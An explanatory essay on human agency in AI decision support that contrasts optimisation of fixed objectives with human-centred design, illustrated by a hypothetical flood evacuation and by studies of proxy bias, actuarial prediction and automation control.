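# Human agency in AI decision support: human-centred design and the optimisation of fixed objectives

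## Decision support, human agency and the two approaches to design

*Autonomy by Design*, a paper in the philosophy of technology by Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), defines AI decision support broadly, as software whose output a person uses as an input to a decision. One example is a hospital alert that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a clinician still has to decide whether to treat. Another is a risk estimate that a judge reads before ruling on parole. The paper also counts a car that does most of the driving while a person watches for failures. The definition excludes devices that act without anyone deciding anything at the time, such as airbags.

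Some designers of decision support systems fix in advance what counts as a good outcome, and the system computes the option that scores best. Others, working in human-centred AI, try to strengthen the judgement and control of the person who decides.

### One decision, from data to outcome

The head of an imaginary city's emergency office has to choose between two evacuation plans. Heavy rain has fallen upstream, and forecasters expect the river to reach the low-lying eastern district during the night. Under Plan A, everyone in the district leaves at once, mostly by car, along two main roads that the police keep open. Under Plan B, the city's buses go first to care homes and households without a car, and the general evacuation starts only when those buses are on their way. Plan A gets more people out early, but Plan B reaches people who cannot leave by themselves.

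The office's decision-support system takes in data from river gauges, rainfall forecasts, a road map and census figures on who lives where. From these, a model estimates how deep the water will be in each street and how long each plan will take. The software turns the estimates into an output, such as a ranking with Plan A first. The head of the office considers the ranking along with whatever else she knows, and decides. The outcome is what then happens, which the model could only estimate, including how traffic moves, whether residents leave and how high the river rises. Some of the outcome is recorded and becomes data for the next flood's estimates.

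Things can go wrong independently at each of these points. The census may be out of date, a tired reader may misunderstand a sound ranking, or a sensible decision may end badly because the storm was a freak event. So a good outcome is weak evidence that the advice was good, and we can infer little from good advice about how well the person used it.

In the flood case, the head of the office is the decision-maker, who uses the system to decide, and the residents are the affected people, whom the decision is about. Buijsman and colleagues note that earlier work on AI and autonomy mostly concerned affected people, such as job candidates assessed by a hiring algorithm, while their own work concerns the decision-maker. A resident never sees the ranking and could have influenced it only earlier, if the city asked her whether she owned a car.

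Suppose the developers set the system to maximise the number of people outside the flood zone by midnight. A healthy driver and a bedridden patient each add one to this number. The number is a fixed objective, a measure of success that someone sets before the system runs and that the system maximises without revising. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, which here is presumably that nobody drowns, and perhaps also that patients on dialysis still get their treatment.

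Proxies are hard to avoid, because a computer can maximise only what someone has found a way to represent. For example, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) describes social media feeds that maximise engagement and lead people to scroll for longer than they meant to. It is much easier to count engagement than to measure whether people were glad to have spent the evening that way.

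### Agency, and what resembles it

Human agency is a person's capacity to shape what happens by choosing and acting on purpose. Sturgeon and colleagues, who built a test of AI assistants around a similar definition, draw on a theory by Barandiaran and others (2009) that sets three conditions. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be a source of its interaction with them, and act according to some norm or value of its own. A spasm in Parkinson's disease fails the last condition because the person's values play no part in the movement. A head of office who signs Plan A merely because it was first on the list is a less obvious case. She started the evacuation, but her own view of what mattered that night played little part in it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of agency remain contentious and that none will match everyone's intuitions, so theirs is best taken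 as a working definition.

Autonomy means self-government, which requires more than influence over what happens. Buijsman and colleagues divide it into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities that good judgement needs, including memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the values behind a choice are the person's own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. The head of the office can halt the buses with one phone call, but her competence is weak if she cannot tell when the flood map is wrong. And if she cares about the midnight count only because the screen has shown her that number for years, that value may not really be her own.

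Buijsman and colleagues do not consider every loss of autonomy a harm. They think it may be unproblematic, for example, if a programmer becomes less able to write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant. They worry far more about people losing the ability to decide, or losing control over their own values.

Agency is different from the feeling of being in control, though the two are easy to confuse. Buijsman and colleagues treat the need to feel autonomous, which psychologists study, as a separate subject from autonomy itself. People use feelings of certainty and doubt to guide their thinking, so when a tool gives no sign that it is failing, they can keep feeling that all is going smoothly while their decisions get worse. A user of flood software might well report feeling in charge if it had a slider marked "priority for vulnerable residents" that recoloured the map but left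 the ranking unchanged. A questionnaire that records this feeling therefore does not measure agency, though the feeling may be worth having.

A person with formal authority to approve a computer's actions may also have less agency than she appears to. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. The human formally has the final say at both of these levels, but how much control that gives her depends on what she can find out and do in the time available.

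Formal authority over an automated system sometimes gives people no real control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic flight-control system, MCAS. The manual did not mention MCAS, and the pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. Although they were formally in command, they lacked the knowledge to take control when the system failed.

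In the flood city, the equivalent would be an approval button with a ninety-second timer, a single plan on the screen, and no indication that the census predates the district's newest care home. Conversely, a resident who refuses to leave has no authority over the plan but still shapes what happens to her. Agency comes in degrees and is hard to document, whereas an approval is a yes or a no with a time and a signature, so an organisation that wants to show that a human was in charge will find it much easier to produce a record of approval than evidence of agency.

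### Human-centred AI

The phrase "human-centred" is older than the current wave of AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes its history as a change in who adapts to whom. Before the Second World War, operators were trained to fit the machine. Afterwards, engineers began to design machines to fit the operator. The problem returned in the 1980s with the personal computer, because developers had mostly designed computer systems for experts. Human-centred design, which starts from the user's needs, developed in response and spurred the growth of human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers work together.

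Human-centred AI applies that tradition to systems that learn from data. *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman's (2021) essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, states the goal as "to amplify, rather than erode, human agency". It opens with his public debates in early 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on the user's known interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that its users could understand and control.

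His 2020 paper made the position more precise. The ten-level scale runs along a single line, so any gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. Shneiderman replaced the line with two separate axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argued that a design can be high on both. His version of human-centred AI therefore does not call for less automation. One of his examples is a camera, which automates much of its operation while the photographer still decides what to photograph. He did not want every device to be high on both axes. Airbags must act faster than anyone can intervene, and people who play the piano generally want to master it themselves.

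Xu's chronology contradicts the claim in Comes's *Sensemaking AI* (2026) that Shneiderman's was the first publication on human-centred AI. Stanford University opened an institute under nearly the same name in 2018, and Riedl and Xu each published a framework in 2019. They did not all mean the same thing by the name. Riedl, as quoted in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), asked designers to treat algorithms as parts of a larger system that includes people. Xu asked for ethical design, technology that fully reflects human intelligence, and products that people can understand and use. The Stanford institute's *What is Human-Centered AI?* describes the approach as putting human needs, values and well-being first throughout development and deployment.

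Later reviews have mostly documented this variety rather than reduced it. Capel and Brereton's 2023 review of research labelled human-centred AI found four clusters of work: explaining what AI systems do, methods for designing and evaluating them, teams of humans and AI, and AI ethics. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) reviewed existing definitions to clarify the concept, then added a new one. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* makes a more basic criticism, that the literature appeals to "the human" without examining the notion, and identifies individualism as one of the assumptions that prominent texts share.

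The label "human-centred" guarantees little about human agency. Comes reviewed 101 papers on human-centred AI and found explainability in 45 and agency in 9. She coded the papers alone, from a single database, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the gap is wide. A system can explain its ranking of evacuation plans clearly and still leave the head of the office unable to change that ranking.

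### Optimisation-driven design

Optimisation-driven design treats a decision as a search. The designer specifies the options and a fixed objective, and the system scores each option and recommends the one that scores highest. Comes is critical of this approach and contrasts it with accounts in which people work out their aims as they go, but she also lists its attractions. It promises to process more data than any person could, reduce the effect of cognitive biases, and work quickly, cheaply and at scale, all of which are serious advantages in a flood.

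Another advantage of optimising a fixed objective is that people can exercise agency earlier, when they choose the objective. The contrast with human-centred design can hide this. A city council could debate the choice in a dry month, with residents in the room, instead of leaving it to one official at midnight, though the objective it chose might not suit the conditions on the night.

Human-centred design can also use optimisation. A tool could compute the best plan for the midnight count, then let the head of the office replace the count with another measure and see the new plan. The two approaches differ in whether the decision-maker can see, question and change the objective once the system is running, or can only accept or reject the result.

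### What makes a decision complex

For many decisions, this difference hardly matters. If two routes to the same hospital differ only in travel time, the faster one is better, and few people will mind that a computer found it.

The evacuation is harder, partly because the facts are uncertain. The river forecast may be wrong, and so may the assumption that the future will resemble the data. Shneiderman gives the example of Google Flu Trends, a system meant to predict outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources. It worked at first, but its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider context, and Google eventually withdrew it. The aims of the evacuation also conflict. Getting the most people out early and reaching the least mobile first call for different plans, and more river data will not settle which matters more. Many parties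 are involved, including bus drivers, care homes, police and the next town downstream, and each knows something the others do not. Time is also short, and Comes points to research in which this kind of pressure led decision-makers to overlook or discard information, or to fail to act on it.

These difficulties make each other worse. With a free day, the head of the office could ring every care home and hear the residents' objections. She doesn't have that time, and at nine in the evening one home rings to report that its lift has failed. An hour ago she was asking how fast the district could empty, but now she may be asking who is unable to get out. Comes takes the term sensemaking from the organisational theorist Karl Weick and uses it for the social process by which people work out what a situation means. She argues that people's objectives change along with their understanding. The midnight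 count, however, will stay as it was unless someone changes it. But the shortage of time that makes a fixed objective risky also makes a quick computed answer valuable.

How much a person should be able to judge and revise on such a night depends on whether the claim is that human agency leads to better decisions or that it is worth keeping even when it does not. It also depends on how the two kinds of design differ in practice, including in the choice of objective and in what the decision-maker can see and change. The remaining question is how to check whether people have exercised agency, since they can sign an approval, be satisfied with the system and get a good outcome without exercising much of it.

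## How a system that optimises a fixed objective reaches its recommendation

People do most of the work behind a ranking of evacuation plans before any rain falls. Before the software can compare plans, someone has to choose an outcome to aim for, pick a proxy for it, decide how much each part of the proxy counts, and state which plans the software may consider and what limits they must respect.

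Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe three ingredients of any such calculation. The objective is the measure to maximise, the decision variable is whatever the decision-maker can set, and the constraints rule some settings out. The method became prominent during the Second World War, when American and Soviet mathematicians and economists looked for ways to stretch limited budgets over tasks as different as wood production and the allocation of air forces. In symbols, the calculation is:

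recommended action = argmax_{a ∈ A} Σ_y P(y | a, x) · U(y)

Here *a* is one possible action, and *A* is the set of actions the constraints allow. *x* is the data available on the night, such as river levels and census figures. Each *y* is a possible result, and P(y | a, x) is the estimated probability of that result if the office takes action *a*, given the data. U(y) is the score the objective assigns to the result. Σ adds up the scores of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability, giving the action's expected score. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected score.

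Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance that both main roads stay open under Plan A, which would earn a speed score of 1.0, and a 20% chance that one road floods, which would earn 0.5. The expected speed score is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A plan certain to score 0.9 would rank equally with Plan A, though a cautious official might much prefer the certain plan. The designers could build her caution into U by giving a flooded road a lower score, but they would have to decide how much lower.

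U is the fixed objective in this calculation, whereas some other systems treat their own objective as uncertain.

### The weight in the flood example

Imagine that the city council dislikes the midnight count because it ignores who gets left behind. The council asks for two measures: speed, and fair access, meaning how well a plan reaches people who cannot leave by themselves. The developers put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them with a weight *w*:

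score = w × speed + (1 − w) × fair access

| | Speed | Fair access | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Plan A wins if speed gets 0.6 of the weight, and Plan B wins if speed and fair access count equally. They tie when the weight on speed, w, is 4/7 (about 0.57), because Plan A's lead of 0.3 on speed and Plan B's lead of 0.4 on fair access are then equal after weighting.

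Better river gauges and a newer census would improve the four scores in the table, but neither would provide a value for *w*. A survey could show what weight residents would choose, and records of past floods might show what weight officials had acted on. The city would still have to decide whether those preferences should determine *w*.

The weight's meaning also depends on how the developers define the scales. If they adopted a stricter standard for perfect access that halved both fair-access scores, Plan A would win at equal weights, by 0.55 to 0.50, even though the plans and the declared weight had not changed.

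A ranking alone doesn't show how close the result is. When speed gets 60% of the weight, Plan A leads by 0.02, and it would lose if its true speed score were 0.86 instead of 0.9. The head of the office would learn more if she were told that Plan A comes first only when speed gets more than 57% of the weight, because she could then consider whether speed should count that much.

### Value judgements in the formulation

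The council could have treated fair access as a constraint instead of weighing it against speed. If it required an access score of at least 0.5, Plan A would be ruled out and Plan B would win however much the council cared about speed. If it required only 0.4 and maximised speed, both plans would pass and Plan A would win. Plan B's much better access would then make no difference, because exceeding the minimum earns no credit.

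Laufer and colleagues point out that optimising under a constraint tends to produce solutions that go no further than the constraint requires. A property developer who maximises profit but must include some rent-stabilised flats has a reason to include the minimum. The researchers also compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private company might maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, whereas a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both approaches take account of access and money, but they could give residents very different bus services. Making a value the sole objective can also go wrong, because a car company that maximised only safety would build cars that stayed parked.

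Choosing which options to list is also a judgement. An optimisation compares only the actions in *A*, so it cannot recommend that the flood city borrow buses from the next town if nobody thought to include that option. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, show how much the list can matter. They consider an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can screen only part of the population. Its fixed objective is the share of the neediest people that it finds, which it can raise by improving its predictions or by screening more people. They calculate how much a small increase in screening adds, relative to an equally small improvement in prediction.

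Software that ranks jobseekers for a fixed number of appointments will never recommend more appointments. Yet in a simplified statistical model, screening more people helps at least as much as improving the predictions, provided that the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency has room to screen no more people than it is trying to find. Most current systems explain about 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. The comparison leaves out costs, so an agency would still need to compare the cost of another caseworker with that of a better model.

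Whether to rank individuals at all is a similar choice. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a mathematical model by Shirali and others. In that model, targeting aid at individuals works better than targeting whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

Computing the answer can involve judgement as well. Finding the best routes for forty buses through hundreds of streets may take too long to do exactly, so engineers simplify the problem or accept an approximate solution. Laufer and colleagues warn that, without a guarantee of how close the approximation is to the best solution, people may unknowingly act on a result that is far from optimal.

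Designers may leave a value out of the objective through carelessness or on purpose. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The mathematics would be the same whether or not the designer knew about the conditions. This is one reason they object to using "optimal" as a justification.

They claim only that a quantitative method does not make these choices neutral, not that the choices always turn out badly. Choosing by instinct also involves value judgements. An official who picks Plan B on a hunch has still traded speed against access, but has left no record of how much weight she gave each.

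### When a proxy diverges from its target

Even when a system's aim is well chosen, its designers need a way to measure it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer means to capture. The paper's main example comes from criminal justice, where developers often train models on re-arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. Research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts re-arrest well can still predict reoffending badly.

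Coston and colleagues argue that validity has to come before fairness, since it is hard to say whether a score treats people fairly without knowing what it measures. Checking whether a measure also predicts related events is a stronger test of validity than checking whether it looks sensible. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, uses placement in foster care as a proxy for harm. Its evaluators found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with injuries. This finding supports the proxy, but it is weak evidence about neglect that leaves no injury.

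A well-known case of proxy failure involved a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for special care programmes. These programmes gave extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. This was reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more and insurers record costs carefully. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large academic hospital.

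They found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of illnesses. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated how much care Black patients needed, even though the cost predictions were accurate.

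To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore substantially reduced the gap that the simulation had exposed, but did not close it.

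Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but this raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, the share would have been 18.3%.

The study covers one algorithm and one hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015, so we cannot infer from it how common such errors are now. It does show that a system can predict its target accurately and still fail to serve its purpose, and that checking predictions against the target alone will not reveal the failure.

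### Predicting an outcome and knowing what would help

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals, where organisations use those predictions to make decisions about the same individuals. Their definition includes a court tool that predicts whether a defendant will be re-arrested, but not the flood software, which chooses between plans for a whole district.

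The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including systems for lending, hiring and child welfare. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in every case. Several objections concern familiar problems, such as poor proxies and training data that do not match the place where an organisation uses the system. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

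The formula requires P(y | a, x), the probability of a result if someone takes a particular action. Many systems instead estimate something closer to P(y | x), how often the result occurred among people with similar data under the practice of the time. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of returning to hospital for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had tended to put them in intensive care. A doctor who gave them less care because of the low score would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

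People at equal risk may also respond differently to help. Two students might each be likely to leave college, one because he is failing and the other because his family is moving away. Extra tutoring might keep the first student enrolled, but it would do nothing about the move.

Kleinberg and others argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and taking the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that such problems are rare and that they found none in their analysis. Their eight cases involved high stakes and widespread systems, so the finding is weaker evidence about routine uses. The disagreement depends on how well people already understand the effect of the action. It is clear without a trial that a bus helps a care-home resident who cannot walk, but the effect of detaining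 a defendant or coaching a student is much less obvious.

Results in practice are mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested a whole advising programme, so the predictions may account for only part of the gain. An observational study of a system that warned Wisconsin schools about likely dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect.

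The health-software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis alert it sold, but Wang and colleagues cite an outside study that found 0.63. (AUC measures how well scores separate patients who develop a condition from those who do not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) According to Liu and colleagues, the alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis and went off for 18% of all hospital patients.

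Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems, rather than critics having to prove harm. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that it fails "on its own terms". The later wording fits the evidence better, since the case studies mainly test developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They do not show that the people who previously made the decisions did any better. A judge without an algorithm also sees a record of arrests, not crimes. Liu and colleagues therefore want institutions to compare a system with whatever they would otherwise use, such as eligibility rules or an official's discretion.

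Newer evidence addresses the critique one part at a time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary choices between models systematically determined applicants' outcomes. According to the paper, this result addresses only one possible failure and does not refute the broader argument.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

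The best evidence for optimisation comes from direct comparisons with people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or statistical rules predict behaviour more accurately. He compared them only on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, and only where both used the same information. He concluded that the rules would never do worse than the experts.

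In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected data on 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois Parole Board. He chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

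Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men. Their predictions of success on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's sum was right in 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of failure. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could mark a case as uncertain.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Recht reports that Grove and others compared 136 predictions in 2000. Mechanical rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were close in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and others covered 48 predictions and favoured statistical methods in 52% and expert judgement in 10%. In many cases, then, the rule only matches the expert, but it is still the better choice if it is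 cheaper and more consistent.

Recht argues that the way people score the contest almost guarantees this result. Take 100 prisoners whose files contain identical data, 30 of whom go on to reoffend. A forecaster who sees only the files cannot tell them apart and has to give them all the same probability, *p*. Suppose a judge marks each forecast by its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better, and the average is:

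0.3 × (p − 1)² + 0.7 × p²

The average score is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the rate at which the group reoffended. A forecaster who gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25, and one who was certain that nobody would reoffend would score 0.30.

Recht proves the general version by sorting a population into groups whose members have identical data. The best prediction for each group depends only on the scoring rule people agreed on beforehand and on how often the outcome occurs in that group. He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that choosing how to score decisions settles which procedure is best. If the score is an average, counting past cases is the natural way to score well.

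The proof uses rates that nobody knows until the outcomes are known. A working rule has to estimate them from earlier cases, and it will go wrong if there are too few cases or the population has changed. Recht notes that hospitals may keep using a medical risk score for decades, although within years it no longer works well. The proof only sets a limit that no forecaster with the same data can beat. The evidence that real rules tend to get nearer to that limit than experts do comes from Meehl's studies.

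An expert may know something that the data leave out. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better forecast than the table. Meehl accepted this, but argued that we should count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and ignore them if their record is worse than the table's.

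The reply works well for parole boards, which see thousands of similar cases, but it helps less in the flood city. When a care home rings to say that its lift has failed, the head of the office has information that the software lacks. But she may manage only a handful of evacuations in her career, too few for anyone to build up a useful count of her exceptions.

Meehl's evidence and the critique by Wang and colleagues are compatible because they address different questions. The evidence shows that, for narrow questions with many comparable cases, a rule will usually predict a chosen outcome at least as accurately as an expert. It does not show whether that outcome was the right one to predict or whether acting on the prediction helps. It also concerns average accuracy, and Recht observes that the person concerned has more reason to care about their own result. Meehl did not want to abolish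 clinicians, and thought their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

### A written objective can be inspected

A written objective also gives people something definite to argue about. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health algorithm's bias to its source because they could see that its target was cost. They could then change the target and measure the difference. If doctors had instead been undervaluing Black patients' needs, researchers might have detected the disparity but would have struggled to isolate its cause, and they could not have retrained the doctors quickly.

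Ordinary official rules often have less explicit goals than a system that optimises a fixed objective. Wang and colleagues describe Johnson and Zhang's argument that agencies rarely state the goals of their eligibility rules precisely or test whether the rules achieve them, which makes it easier for interest groups to get a favoured category added. To state an objective, an agency would at least have to say what the categories are for.

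Inspecting an algorithm requires access to it, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as unusual because companies generally keep such algorithms secret. Simple rules are easier to inspect and need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants, had 137 pieces of information about each person. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with two pieces of information predicted nearly as well.

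People who can read a system's objective may still be unable to change its decisions. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, which wrongly flagged some 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to contest them. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that attract organisations to these systems. In the flood city, publishing the weight of 0.6 would let a resident without a car see why the buses were not coming first, but to change that she would also need a council willing to reconsider it before the next flood.

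## What human-centred approaches claim about agency and control

Even the head of the flood office has little say in the weight if she can only accept or reject the ranking. Researchers who want people to have more control than this make several independent claims. One is that automation need not reduce human control. Another is that people do not govern themselves if they cannot tell when a system is failing or notice that their own values have shifted. Some researchers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a decision that no human controlled. Others argue that people work out their aims while dealing with a complex problem, so nobody can fix those aims beforehand.

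### High automation with high control

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale treats more automation as less human control. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken it more seriously than he expected. In 2000 he, Parasuraman and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The flood software automates most of the first two and leaves the last to people. Shneiderman thinks this refinement kept the assumption that designers should aim for full automation. He sees the same one-dimensional thinking in the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars.

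His two-axis alternative assumes that automation and human control can vary independently, and that people perform best with high levels of both when a task is complex and poorly understood. In his most detailed example, he compares four designs for providing pain relief to hospital patients.

| Design | What the machine does | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|
| Drip bag | Delivers a fixed amount of morphine regularly | Little or nothing |
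| Automatic pump | Chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors | Little or nothing |
| Trigger with a lockout | Enforces a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours | Squeezes the trigger to control the medication within those limits |
| Trigger with adaptive dosing | Chooses a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease, and prevents overdoses | Squeezes the trigger for more relief, and can find out why the pump limits it |

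Shneiderman rates the drip bag low on both human control and automation, and the adaptive trigger high on both. The automatic pump rates high only on automation. Its weakness is that its sensors do not measure the patient's pain. The patient knows how much pain she is in, so her control improves the result.

But the last two designs also give his critics an argument. A patient with the simple trigger has some control over the size of the dose. The adaptive pump takes over that decision, so she loses it, as the older scale would predict. Shneiderman could reply that she wants relief, not a particular number of milligrams, and that she still decides when she needs more of it.

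Both sides are partly right, because they mean different kinds of control. A person may control each decision, the goal, or only whether the machine keeps running. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the goal and lets the device decide when to switch the heating on and off. A factory supervisor with an emergency button may control only whether the machine keeps running. In the flood city, the head of the office might choose each bus route, set the weight on speed, or only be able to halt the evacuation. If the software chooses a route, she does not, so for that decision the trade-off between human control and automation remains. She can still let the software choose the routes while she sets the weight, a combination that fits on Shneiderman's two axes but not on the single scale. Being able only to halt the evacuation gives her much less control, since stopping halfway could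 be worse than either plan.

It also matters which people have control. Shneiderman hopes that by 2040 self-driving cars will combine high automation with high human control. He expects drivers to need less control, while staff in regional centres supervise thousands of cars, much as air-traffic controllers supervise planes. Humans would have a lot of control over the traffic, but the person in the car would have less than a driver has now.

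He does not want people to control everything either. Xu describes over-automation and over-control as separate risks in the framework, and Shneiderman gives several examples of devices that guard against over-control. On some jet engines, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman also expects computers to take over more of a task as its conditions become standard, as happened with lifts. Conditions are far less standard in a flood that threatens a different set of streets each time.

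The framework is more useful for describing designs than for proving that one of them works better. Shneiderman illustrates it with successful products such as cameras and lifts, but acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control. Without those measures, people who disagree about whether the adaptive pump belongs in the top corner have no way to settle it.

### Noticing failures and changes in one's values

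Control over a goal is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the system is serving it. In their argument about competence, Buijsman and colleagues claim that a person can govern herself in an area of work only if she can tell whether her decisions are advancing her own aims. Feelings of doubt help her do this, but most AI systems give no reliable sign of failure that would prompt them. Users therefore struggle to know when to follow the advice and when to question it, which makes them less autonomous.

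People can usually tell when a simpler tool isn't working properly. A broken shovel looks broken before anyone digs with it. Even with a complicated tool like an MRI scanner, radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has stopped holding their breath, and they pause the scan because the images would be inaccurate. But an image-recognition system that relies too heavily on colour may mistake another bright yellow object for a banana without anything on the screen looking unusual. A confidence score would help only if it were reliable, and researchers have made small changes to images that led systems to give badly wrong answers with high confidence.

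Someone could accept all this and still deny that it threatens autonomy. A parole official who decides to follow Burgess's simple sum every time because she trusts its track record has adopted a policy for her own reasons, and she does not need to spot each mistake. This seems right, but if the prison population changes, she needs some sign that the record no longer applies. That requires less than noticing every error, and designers might provide it with a warning that a case is unlike the data the system learned from. Buijsman and colleagues recommend such warnings but acknowledge that evidence for them is still missing.

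They do not object to every lost ability either. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters, because calculators are very reliable and serious errors are easy to spot. People often give up independence in a small task to get better at a larger one. The argument therefore has to show that the particular ability lost matters, not just that people have lost one. Adding up the seats on forty buses is like mental arithmetic, but deciding who should get the first seats is a different kind of task. Judging from a scan whether a lump is cancerous lies somewhere in between, and accepting that some losses rarely matter does not settle how to classify it.

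Buijsman and colleagues' argument about authenticity concerns people's values. They take an example from Karlan, in which a hiring manager believes in treating candidates fairly but uses a filter to reduce 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she has unwittingly acted against a value she still holds. They also warn that her values could gradually change. They accept that values develop over a lifetime and that such changes can be authentic, but they suggest that the person must at least be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise, she cannot judge whether it fits her most central commitments. Some early experiments suggest that repeated use of a system might shift people's values without their noticing, in which case the new values may not be authentic.

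But people have always absorbed values without noticing. A junior doctor picks up a hospital ward's attitude to risk from older colleagues and may not remember choosing it. If every unnoticed influence made a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have authentic values. Buijsman and colleagues can reply that they ask only whether the person could *in principle* become aware of the change. Read loosely, though, this condition excludes very little, since even the head of the flood office could become aware of her attachment to the midnight count if a colleague pointed it out. The argument needs a stricter condition that still allows for some unnoticed influence, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers do not agree on one.

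There is a more practical reason to worry about values, however that dispute is settled. An organisation may be able to restore a lost competence by removing the system, but changed values are harder to detect, and people who hold them may resist changing them back.

### Responsibility and meaningful human control

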